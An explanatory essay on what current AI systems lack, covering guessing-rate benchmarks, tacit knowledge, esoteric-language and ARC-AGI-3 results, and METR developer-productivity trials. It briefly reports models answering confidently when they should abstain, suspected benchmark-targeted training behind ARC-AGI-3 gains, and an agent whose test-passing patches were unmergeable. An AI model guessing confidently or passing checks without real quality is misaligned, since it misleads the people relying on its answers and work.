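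"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and declining to answer earns zero. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better by declining.

### How often models guess

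The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that already penalises wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that included business, law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised version of October 2026, defines what the company calls the hallucination rate:

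$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures overconfidence rather than ignorance. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten incorrectly has a rate of 100%, while one that answers ten correctly and declines the rest has a rate of zero.

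Artificial Analysis announced guessing rates for four leading models in October and November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50%, according to the October announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate, at 59%, according to the November announcement, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

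Models that know more do not necessarily guess less. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and together with the other published figures it gives roughly this division of all questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
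| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Of the three models, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. Its guessing rate, calculated from rounded scores, is higher than the 59% that Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates can change quickly. In September 2026, before the revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive net score.

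A wrong guess does more harm when it is hard to check. As Artificial Analysis points out, an attempt that might not work can still be useful when coding a new feature, since tests can expose the failure. Someone who asks what a forgotten clause in an old shipping contract meant has no such test. If only one document explained the clause, the model is likely to be wrong, and the person will have trouble finding a source to check its answer. A confident wrong answer may then go into a letter to the customer. Asking another model may not help much, because it was probably trained on similar text.

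### Knowing more than one can tell

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Not all unwritten knowledge is tacit. The billing employee could explain the pricing rules in an afternoon if asked, but the chemical plant's operators might struggle to describe the smell that worries them.

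*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) uses the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge by its source. Somatic knowledge comes from having a body and dealing with the physical world, as the operators did. Collective knowledge belongs to a group, and its members pick it up by taking part. The paper mentions food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. They disagreed less after reviewing one another's work, but adding rules did not help.

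A model can learn some things that people can't explain. English speakers say "a big red bus", not "a red big bus", though few could state the rule. Nearly every page of English follows it, so a network that learns to predict the next word learns the order. Spangher and colleagues also count the ability to make sense of a vague request as tacit knowledge that models have clearly acquired.

How well a model learns something in pretraining depends on how much text people leave behind when they use that knowledge. Shaw calls these traces a "digital shadow". English word order has an enormous digital shadow. But when an operator smells oil and tightens a valve, the only trace may be a line in the maintenance log that records the tightening but not the smell. A model could read every such log and learn that operators tighten valves, without learning when to do it.

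### Measuring what written criteria miss

Developers often train models on stated criteria, such as tests, written principles or marking rubrics. Spangher and colleagues wanted to know how much of people's judgement such criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had made during ordinary work or leisure. The judgements came from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Each of the 42 tasks is to predict an outcome, such as whether a project's maintainers accepted a code change, whether a paper won a prize, or whether readers voted for a joke.

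They divide the preference for a text X into four parts:

$$P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + \varepsilon(X)$$

V is what a program can check, such as whether a code change makes failing tests pass. A is what a program cannot check directly but somebody can describe to a judge, such as whether the message accompanying the change explains what changed and why. T is the part of a shared preference not covered by V or A, and ε is noise and personal taste.

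For each task they built three predictors. The first used only programs, and the second also used written criteria, which language models proposed and applied. The third was a model trained directly on the texts and people's decisions about them. The verifiability gap is how much the written criteria add to the programs. The articulability gap is how much training on real decisions adds to the programs and criteria together.

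The score is the chance that a predictor ranks a preferred text above one that people passed over, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. For votes on short stories on a Reddit forum, programs and criteria together scored 0.665 and the directly trained model scored 0.792. The criteria therefore captured

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

of what the trained model could predict. The remaining 43% is the top of the range that Spangher and colleagues give for this task, 34% to 43%.

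The articulability gap was 8% to 28% across the coding tasks and 8% to 26% in mathematics. It was largest in fiction and academic peer review. Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on another Reddit forum, which surprised the researchers. Gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision, as one would expect if some of what written criteria miss is collective knowledge.

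The researchers checked whether they had missed the right criteria by estimating what a longer search would add. They counted how many of the latest proposals were new, which is Turing's method again, and found that searching longer would add little. Better prompts for the judging models didn't close the gap either. They also corrected for giveaways such as the time of day somebody posted a text. They claim only that the other explanations they tested don't account for the gap, not that it consists of tacit knowledge.

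The result is somewhat encouraging for AI, because the best predictor was a language model, and a small one by 2026 standards. It learned something the written criteria had missed, so the gap is between teaching a machine with written criteria and teaching it with recorded decisions, rather than between machines and people. But for most tasks, the model had thousands of recorded decisions to learn from. A small firm's billing department may have only a few dozen awkward cases, with no record of who was pleased with the outcome.

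Relying on stated criteria may also push a model away from what people want. Spangher and colleagues used a trained model and a set of written criteria to choose among machine-written answers. The trained model's top choice ranked, on average, around the 70th percentile on the written criteria, while the answer that scored best on the criteria ranked only around the 60th percentile according to the trained model. People didn't judge those answers, and nobody trained a new model on either set of preferences, so the comparison is only weak evidence of what would happen in training.

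Their remedies depend on the size of the gap. Written instructions and rubrics will probably be enough for a small one. For a large one, they suggest learning from behaviour, through recordings of people at work, apprenticeship and feedback from colleagues. They also suggest interviews designed to draw out knowledge that people find hard to describe. They would leave some work to people, and speculate that AI may never do certain tasks well. One example, borrowed from Collins and Martin Kusch, is writing a genuine love letter. The speculation is persuasive for love letters, where it matters who is writing, but much less so for reviewing code.

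### Missing knowledge inside software

Even well-documented software depends on things that are hard to find in the code. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They found 55 tasks that no agent solved. Twelve of these needed no more than ten changed lines in a single file, and the benchmark's human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour.

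One bug involved matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution Mac screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution for display. When a user saved and reopened a figure, the library saved the doubled value and then doubled it again, so a resolution of 200 became 400 and then 800. The accepted fix is three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent identified the doubling and found the right file, but it tried to prevent the doubling altogether by editing four files that deal with displays.

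Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern in most of the twelve failures. The best agent located the right file every time and edited it in ten cases. They attribute ten failures to poor architectural judgement, usually because the agent repaired a symptom in one part of the program when the cause was in another. One failure came from not knowing how TeX, a typesetting system, formats mathematics. In the last case, the agent found a correct fix and then abandoned it.

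So only one of the twelve unsolved tasks is clearly a case of missing facts. The ten architectural failures could be failures of reasoning, since the agents could read the code, or the agents may have lacked something the maintainers knew about how the parts should fit together. The tests may also have played a role, since fixes for the unsolved tasks had to make about twice as many failing tests pass as fixes for 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. Each agent had one run per task, and the newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, so later models may well have solved some of the twelve.

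As a reason to expect such trouble, Shaw reports one engineer's complaint that software development is an oral tradition, in which little is written down, most of that is obsolete, and the important parts are the reasons for decisions. People change jobs so often that these reasons steadily disappear. At a 2026 conference on software architecture, several papers used AI to recover the design of programs from their code. The AI systems largely found the modules and their dependencies but largely failed to recover the ideas behind that structure.

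Some of the missing knowledge is about who relies on what. Shaw describes a component that measured wafers in a semiconductor factory and collected some data only for its own use. When its developer changed that data, users elsewhere complained because they had been relying on it without telling him. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble if other users had already worked around it. The change would look harmless to an agent that read only the component's code.

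### What recordings, search and questions can supply

Like an AI system, a newly hired engineer doesn't know why the old billing system rounds down, and finds out by reading old messages and asking people. If a company records its meetings and keeps its discussions, an agent could search years of them in minutes. Shaw mentions Unblocked, a tool that tries to reconstruct the context of a software project from fragments of notes and conversations.

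This reply is strong for knowledge that people have stated somewhere or could state if asked. Shaw calls context implicit when somebody could in principle infer it from other information, and tacit when it is undocumented and often unconscious. Many design reasons are probably implicit, because engineers argue about them at length before settling on a design. Recordings would help less with the plant operators' sense of smell, or with what experienced developers know about their own code without realizing it.

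Unblocked needs access to all of a project's internal discussions, but a company may not want to share them or may never have kept them. Gröpler and colleagues warn that connecting a model to a company's project-management software is only as useful as the data in that software, which staff may use inconsistently. Search also can't find decisions that engineers made in conversation and never wrote down.

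An agent can overcome many of these limits by asking a colleague, but it has to notice that it needs to ask. It could mistake the northern customer's late payments for a fault in the system and add the penalties. The employee could have explained the exception in one sentence, but the agent may see no reason to ask if it has only the code and the records.

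## Learning an unfamiliar domain while working on it

New employees rarely know a business when they join it. They learn from manuals, colleagues and their own mistakes. If an agent could do the same quickly enough, gaps in its training text would matter much less. The clearest experiments on this have agents write programs in deliberately odd languages or play video games without being told the rules, tasks that almost nobody does for a living.

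### Rare languages with only a manual

Brainfuck is a programming language with eight commands, which step along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. People invent such "esoteric" languages as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck can in principle compute anything that Python can, but models have seen far less of it. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted 684,596 GitHub projects tagged Python and 2,028 tagged Brainfuck. Their benchmark includes four other languages: Befunge-98, whose programs run in several directions across a grid; Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks; Shakespeare, whose programs read like play scripts; and Unlambda, which builds everything out of functions applied to other functions.

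The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. Each model received documentation for the language and a description of the problem, and its program had to produce exactly the right output on six tests. The best of the five models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than 9 problems (11.2%), and all the solved problems were among the 20 easiest.

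Extra help made little difference. Three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The best result came when a model could run its program on the language's interpreter, the software that executes the code, and revise it up to five times. Even with this feedback, every model scored zero in Whitespace.

The kind of mistake varied between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 more often wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, for instance by changing the cell next to the right one. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to how rare each language is, but the form of the language probably matters too, since by their own count Befunge-98 has fewer GitHub projects (86) than Whitespace (125).

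The documentation didn't bring the models close to their usual standard, as it should have if they had lacked only knowledge. But these languages are deliberately awkward, and a person who knows Python would struggle with them too. Examples seem to help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment with Pyth, a rare language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%.

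### The same problems with a workspace

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up published in June, tested six agents on the problems. It left out Unlambda because that language's interpreter was slow. For each language, each agent worked through all 80 problems in order in one long session. It could save files, run programs without limit, and submit up to three answers to each problem. After each submission, it learned only how many of the six hidden tests had passed.

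| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Average over four rare languages | Brainfuck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 78.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% | 5.0% |

The six agents' scores spanned only 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real Python issues, but 88.4 points in the rare languages. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 would have seemed almost equally good at ordinary Python repairs.

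GPT-5.4 had solved two of the 80 Brainfuck problems from the documentation alone, but it solved 79 in the workspace. The low scores in the first study were therefore poor evidence that the model could not cope with an unfamiliar language. Rarity also no longer predicted difficulty, since all six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, although GitHub has about 16 times as many Brainfuck projects.

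The logs show that the strongest agents succeeded by writing little Brainfuck themselves. On one early problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. Anyone writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember which cell holds which number, and a small edit can break everything after it. In Python, the agent could name the cells, write a routine for printing numbers once, and reuse it in later problems. Sharma and colleagues call this approach metaprogramming, and their instructions to the agents had not suggested it.

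When the researchers barred the agents from writing programs to generate their Brainfuck code, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The generators didn't have to be in Python. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with generators written in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

The researchers then tried passing the method on to three weaker agents. They first gave the agents written advice to generate the code from another language, build reusable parts, test them, and regenerate faulty code instead of patching it by hand. With this advice, Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, while GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 to 8. Next they added a small library of working helper code for jobs such as assigning memory cells and printing decimal numbers. The library contained no solutions to the problems, but with it Sonnet solved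 64, as many as Opus, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, while Haiku 4.5 solved only 7.

So Sonnet seems to have been unable to build the tools, even when it knew it should. This weakens the hope that experts can close the gap by writing down how they work. An agent that could make good use of an accountant's spreadsheet might gain little from a description of the accountant's method. Writing down missing facts may help more, since an agent can apply a payment rule as soon as it has read it.

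Extra attempts did not make up for the lack of a method. Haiku stayed near the bottom whether it could run three programs per problem or an unlimited number, while Opus improved with each increase. Opus also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as much output as Sonnet, because it found a reusable approach early that reduced the work on later problems.

### Thinly documented is not undocumented

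Brainfuck is rare in training text but has a complete public specification. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the companies' training data, and they don't claim that the languages were new to the models.

The interpreter is a bigger advantage. It runs a program and accurately shows what happened, so an agent that has misunderstood a command can find out at once. An agent working on the billing system has no comparable way to test how the northern customer will react. It could add a late-payment penalty, wait two months, and learn only that the customer had stopped ordering, possibly for some other reason.

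Sharma and colleagues chose these languages to represent the private programming languages, configuration formats and tools that companies build for themselves. The comparison is fair because most of these also run on a computer and produce error messages, but it is much weaker for the chemical plant, where an agent cannot safely try every valve to see what happens.

The agents could also fall back on Python, so they coped with an unfamiliar language by turning its problems into familiar ones. This is a valuable skill, but it only works in domains where problems can be converted that way. A programmer can write tax rules as code, but can't do the same with a feeling that a customer is about to complain, at least until somebody has worked out what prompts that feeling.

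### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but has no documentation explaining what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from text would help as little as possible (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten had finished.

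Chollet's framework treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so the benchmark counts actions. If a typical successful tester finished a level in *h* actions and the model took *a*, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels carry more weight, because early ones can be solved by luck.

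To limit costs, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. In a five-level game, the first level has one-fifteenth of the weight. A model that finished only the first level of every game, at the slowest permitted pace, would therefore score

$$\frac{1}{15} \times \left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^2 \approx 0.27\%$$

The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% in March 2026. GPT-5.4, which solved nearly every problem in the rare languages, scored 0.2%. In the games it had no stated goal, files of its own or interpreter, all of which it had in the rare-language experiments.

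Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. OpenAI said the model had carried out the later training of a smaller model by itself. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto Romero asked how it could do that and still fail at games most people can beat. Two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol's result, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

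Its overall score depended heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI used similar settings with GPT-5.6 Sol. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest pairs of scores.

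| Model | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, at 81.2%. Preserving its reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra more than thinking harder about each move. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best standard score.

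GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking where things were. As with the Python generators, the model converted something unfamiliar into a notation it could handle easily. A small open model from Tufa Labs did this more literally, turning each game into Python variables and playing through code, which won it an ARC Prize award in the summer.

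Counting actions leaves out the cost of the reasoning the model does to learn each game, which is still high. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people can finish most of the games in a few minutes.

### Did the models learn to learn, or practise for the test?

Companies can train a model for a kind of puzzle without seeing the test. The model generates thousands of similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on its successes. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this, deliberate or not, had already weakened the two earlier versions of the benchmark. In one test, Gemini 3 was given a puzzle as grids of numbers. The prompt did not explain which colour each number stood for, yet the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colours, such as green for 3.

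The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same suspicion about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same type, though the test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

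Practice probably explains some of the rise, but it would have to be fairly general practice, because the scored games are private and the designers made them differ from the public ones. Knowing the format isn't enough either. In ARC Prize's results for October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 5.8%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%.

According to the original paper, models reason well only in domains where they already have enough knowledge and get exact feedback on whether they are right. The autumn scores count against the first condition, unless the models had gained that knowledge from training on similar games. The scores do little to test the second condition, because the games show clearly when a player has finished a level.

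In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the model's rule-building impressive, but said the key question was how robust it would be, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended work. Early experience with its successor gives that expectation some support. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, but the difficulty is striking in a model that had just worked out the aim of every game in the test. A person's wishes are harder to infer than a game's goal, partly because people don't give the clear signal of success that a game gives when a level is complete.

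### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and methods a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through something new. A retired bookkeeper, for example, may work quickly through a familiar ledger but be slow to pick up a new card game.

Ryan Greenblatt argues that models have high crystallised intelligence and lower fluid intelligence, and that this accounts for much of the difference between them and people. The two are closely correlated in people because their study time and memory are limited, so someone who knows a great deal has usually learned it quickly. Models train for much longer and remember far more, so their knowledge doesn't show that they learn quickly, and people who judge a model by its knowledge overestimate it. Greenblatt wrote before the models of autumn 2026 came out, and has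 since revised the forecasts he gave with the argument.

He also distinguishes quick adaptation during a task from efficient learning over a longer period, and thinks models are relatively better at the first. The later results fit this view quite well. An agent can master a game in one sitting, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether it would be better at a job after a month of work.

The replies to Greenblatt disagree about where fluid intelligence comes from. One commenter thinks pretraining gives models only a weak ability to learn from their input, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes this ability strong only within the topics the training covers. On this account, a model learns quickly only in subjects it already knows well, whereas a person can reason well about a subject they know little about. This commenter would predict both the Witness result and the agents'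 success with Brainfuck, which they achieved by moving the work into Python.

Another commenter strongly disagrees, arguing that pretraining supplies the main components of intelligence but connects them badly for solving problems. In this view, reinforcement learning then teaches the model to use them by breaking work into parts, checking it and recognising which of its skills are reliable. The commenter expects these habits to carry over to new subjects and to help most on long tasks, where small gains in reliability accumulate.

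A simpler explanation is that models lack the relevant practice. They have been trained to predict an enormous amount of text and then to complete millions of fairly short tasks. Rebuilding a large program requires a model to adapt over several days, which it has never had to do before. If this explanation is right, models may have no special deficit in fluid intelligence, and longer training tasks could remove much of the problem.

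Greenblatt partly agrees, but he thinks people who had only ever done varied and difficult eight-hour school projects would probably succeed at a year-long one. They would struggle at first, then learn how to do it from the project itself. The commenter, who once taught philosophy, replies that students who had written only short, formulaic essays had trouble with serious long ones, and that good researchers have usually completed a few long projects already. Both accept that people need only a few examples. Greenblatt considers this the key point, because learning from few examples is what he means by fluid intelligence, and a model that learned efficiently enough could also learn from a long task while doing it.

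Researchers could help settle this by training a model on many week-long tasks in some subjects, then testing it on week-long tasks in others. If the training also helped in the new subjects, missing experience would be the better explanation. If it helped only in the practised subjects, Greenblatt's account would look stronger.

### Learning within a session and learning that lasts

In these experiments, the agents learned almost entirely in context, keeping what they learned as text in the session or as files in the workspace. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software has to drop or summarise earlier material. This can hurt performance, as the two ARC-AGI-3 setups show. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower in the setup that kept only its own notes from one move to the next.

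In-context learning became much stronger during 2026. In the first language study, three worked examples added less than one point. In the second, the best agents built a set of tools over 80 problems and needed less effort as they went on. This was partly because they could save Python routines, which stay intact without being summarised and which an agent can run without remembering how they work.

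Saved notes can also carry learning into a later session. In a November test with simulated humanoid robots, Artificial Analysis let each model practise a task five times and save instructions for itself before it faced new rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and earned full marks for playing a toy piano. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, so five attempts and a page of notes were not enough to learn how to grip clothes. All the scores were measured after the practice, so they don't show how much it helped.

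Continual learning in the stricter sense would change the model itself. The closest equivalent in the ARC competitions is test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on a puzzle's examples before answering. It helped raise the best score on the first ARC benchmark to 53.5% in 2024, and a small model that used it won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 24%. The winning score in 2026 was 91.25%. Faisal credits that year's gains partly to adaptation during the test, though not every such method changes the model's parameters. When the parameters do change, the software usually restores the original model after each puzzle, so what the model learned doesn't carry over to the next one.

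Lasting changes are harder to make because the model needs something to train on. One commenter in the Greenblatt thread suggests that a system could turn each new problem at work into practice tasks with automatic checks and train itself on them. That could work for a private programming language, but for the billing department, somebody would first have to decide what counts as a good answer to an angry customer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have debated whether AI needs continual learning to do most jobs.

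Notes may be enough for much of what the billing employee knows. An agent can write down in one line that the northern customer pays sixty days late by agreement, and an agent that reads the line next month is as well informed as one that remembers. Skill is harder to store this way. Sonnet 4.6 did no better on Brainfuck after reading a good written account of how a better agent worked, so an agent's notes to itself might also fail to improve its skill unless it can save working tools too.

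## From a bounded task to a whole project or job

An agent that remembered every payment rule would still do only part of the billing employee's job. The employee also decides which disputes are worth pursuing, notices when a new discount contradicts an old promise, and tells the sales team that half the complaints come from one confusing line on the invoice. Nobody assigns these things, and they come up during other work, so a list of the employee's tasks would probably leave them out.

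### One feature from request to maintenance

Second Thoughts' *I’m a Senior Software Engineer*, a GPT-4-era blog essay, gives an example from a former Google engineer who helped build Writely, the web word processor that became Google Docs, and later worked on its search feature. The feature had to search every document a person could open, including other people's. A search engine relies on an index, which lists the documents containing each word. The team found that, on average, only 1.1 people could open each document, so it gave each person a private index and copied each shared document into the index of everyone who could open it.

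The remaining work looked like a list of tasks: build the indexes, update them after every edit, and answer searches from them. But when the team switched the feature on, the servers collapsed. Indexing needed about six times as much computing power as planned, and the engineers spent months finding out why. Possible explanations were that people edited more often than expected or that a bug was indexing documents too many times. To check an explanation, the engineers often had to add code that recorded more data, then wait a week or two for that code to reach the live servers.

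The cause was a few hundred files among hundreds of millions. The engineer's illustration is a sign-up sheet for a company picnic, which thousands of people can open and thousands edit. If we put each number at 3,000, including the number of words in the sheet, it needs

$$3{,}000 \times 3{,}000 \times 3{,}000 = 27 \text{ billion index entries}$$

A million ordinary documents with 1.1 readers, ten edits and 500 words each would need 5.5 billion in total. The average of 1.1 readers may have been accurate, but it was the wrong number to plan with. The feature would have failed even if every programmer had done their own part properly.

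There is still work to do after the diagnosis. One possible fix would be to update the index for such files once an hour, but somebody would have to judge whether people would mind searching slightly old text, which a specification is unlikely to cover. If the company later wanted to let whole departments share folders, whoever did the work would need to remember why the indexes were private and how the picnic sheet had affected them. Somebody might also ask whether people wanted better search at all, or just fewer files.

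An agent from 2026 with access to the logs could probably test the engineers' guesses much faster than they did. It would still have to wait for data from the live servers, and to question a plan even though all its figures looked right.

### Small projects and large ones

The same engineer makes the general argument in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. A programmer who finishes one part of a large project also understands the problem a little better. Twenty small hints from different parts may eventually lead to a new approach to the whole. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody puts the hints together.

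The essay compares two projects. Three people built the first version of Writely in about four months, or one person-year of work. They fixed problems as they arose and could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a system for searching the records that web applications produce, took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. Midway through, its largest customer left and new ones were hard to find. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was the ability to process large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, which it had treated as a minor detail. It then spent several years building on that ability.

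The engineer says the habits that worked at Writely would often have got in the way at Scalyr. This is a reply to the idea, which Greenblatt shares, that an agent able to plan and correct its mistakes can take on longer and longer projects by repeatedly applying the same skills.

The essay is from late 2025, when agents completed about half of the two-hour tasks in METR's tests, and its forecast that full automation of software engineering would take until the 2030s starts from that level of performance. Its use of person-years to measure project size has also held up poorly, because person-years are a poor guide to how much a project depends on somebody rethinking it. The Bun port replaced about three person-years of work, three times as much as Writely, but it involved far fewer decisions about what to build because Bun already existed.

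Most of the evidence that projects on Scalyr's scale pose a special difficulty comes from one person's experience. Human limits may explain part of that difficulty, since dozens of engineers can't reread every design note before each decision and an agent perhaps could. But Scalyr's team could not have learned which minor detail to build the company around by rereading the notes.

### Experienced developers in code they knew

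In early 2025, METR tested whether AI helped people who already had this kind of familiarity with a project. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

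$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time without AI}} - 1$$

The researchers estimated *S* at 0.19, after adjusting for how difficult the developers expected each task to be. A task that takes two hours without AI would therefore take about 2 hours and 23 minutes with it. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

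On average, these developers had made 1,500 changes to projects of more than a million lines, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer explained that the team knew what data the code would handle, while the model lacked context, such as the need to keep a certain odd line to support older versions. Giving the model this context was very hard. AI did help with unfamiliar work. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours.

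Becker and colleagues list this undocumented knowledge among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown, along with the size of the projects and the developers' excessive faith in the tools. The evidence for its role comes from what developers said. The researchers didn't test whether the AI did better with the knowledge written down, so the trial can't show how much of the 19% slowdown the lack of documentation explains.

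That result is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

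Both figures are probably too low, because of who took part and what they worked on. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand and one that takes 20. AI saves 10% of the time on the short tasks and cuts the long one to two hours. If the developer submits only the short tasks, the experiment finds a time saving of 10%, even though AI would cut the total from 40 hours to 20, a saving of 50%.

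METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. Some developers ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took. Others chose different work because they had AI, so the hours they saved may not correspond to the value they gained. Still, the 19% figure is not good evidence that current AI slows experienced programmers down.

### Passing tests and passing review

METR also had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 issues from two of the projects in the first trial (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers guessed that solutions like these needed another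 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the original programmers had spent on a typical issue.

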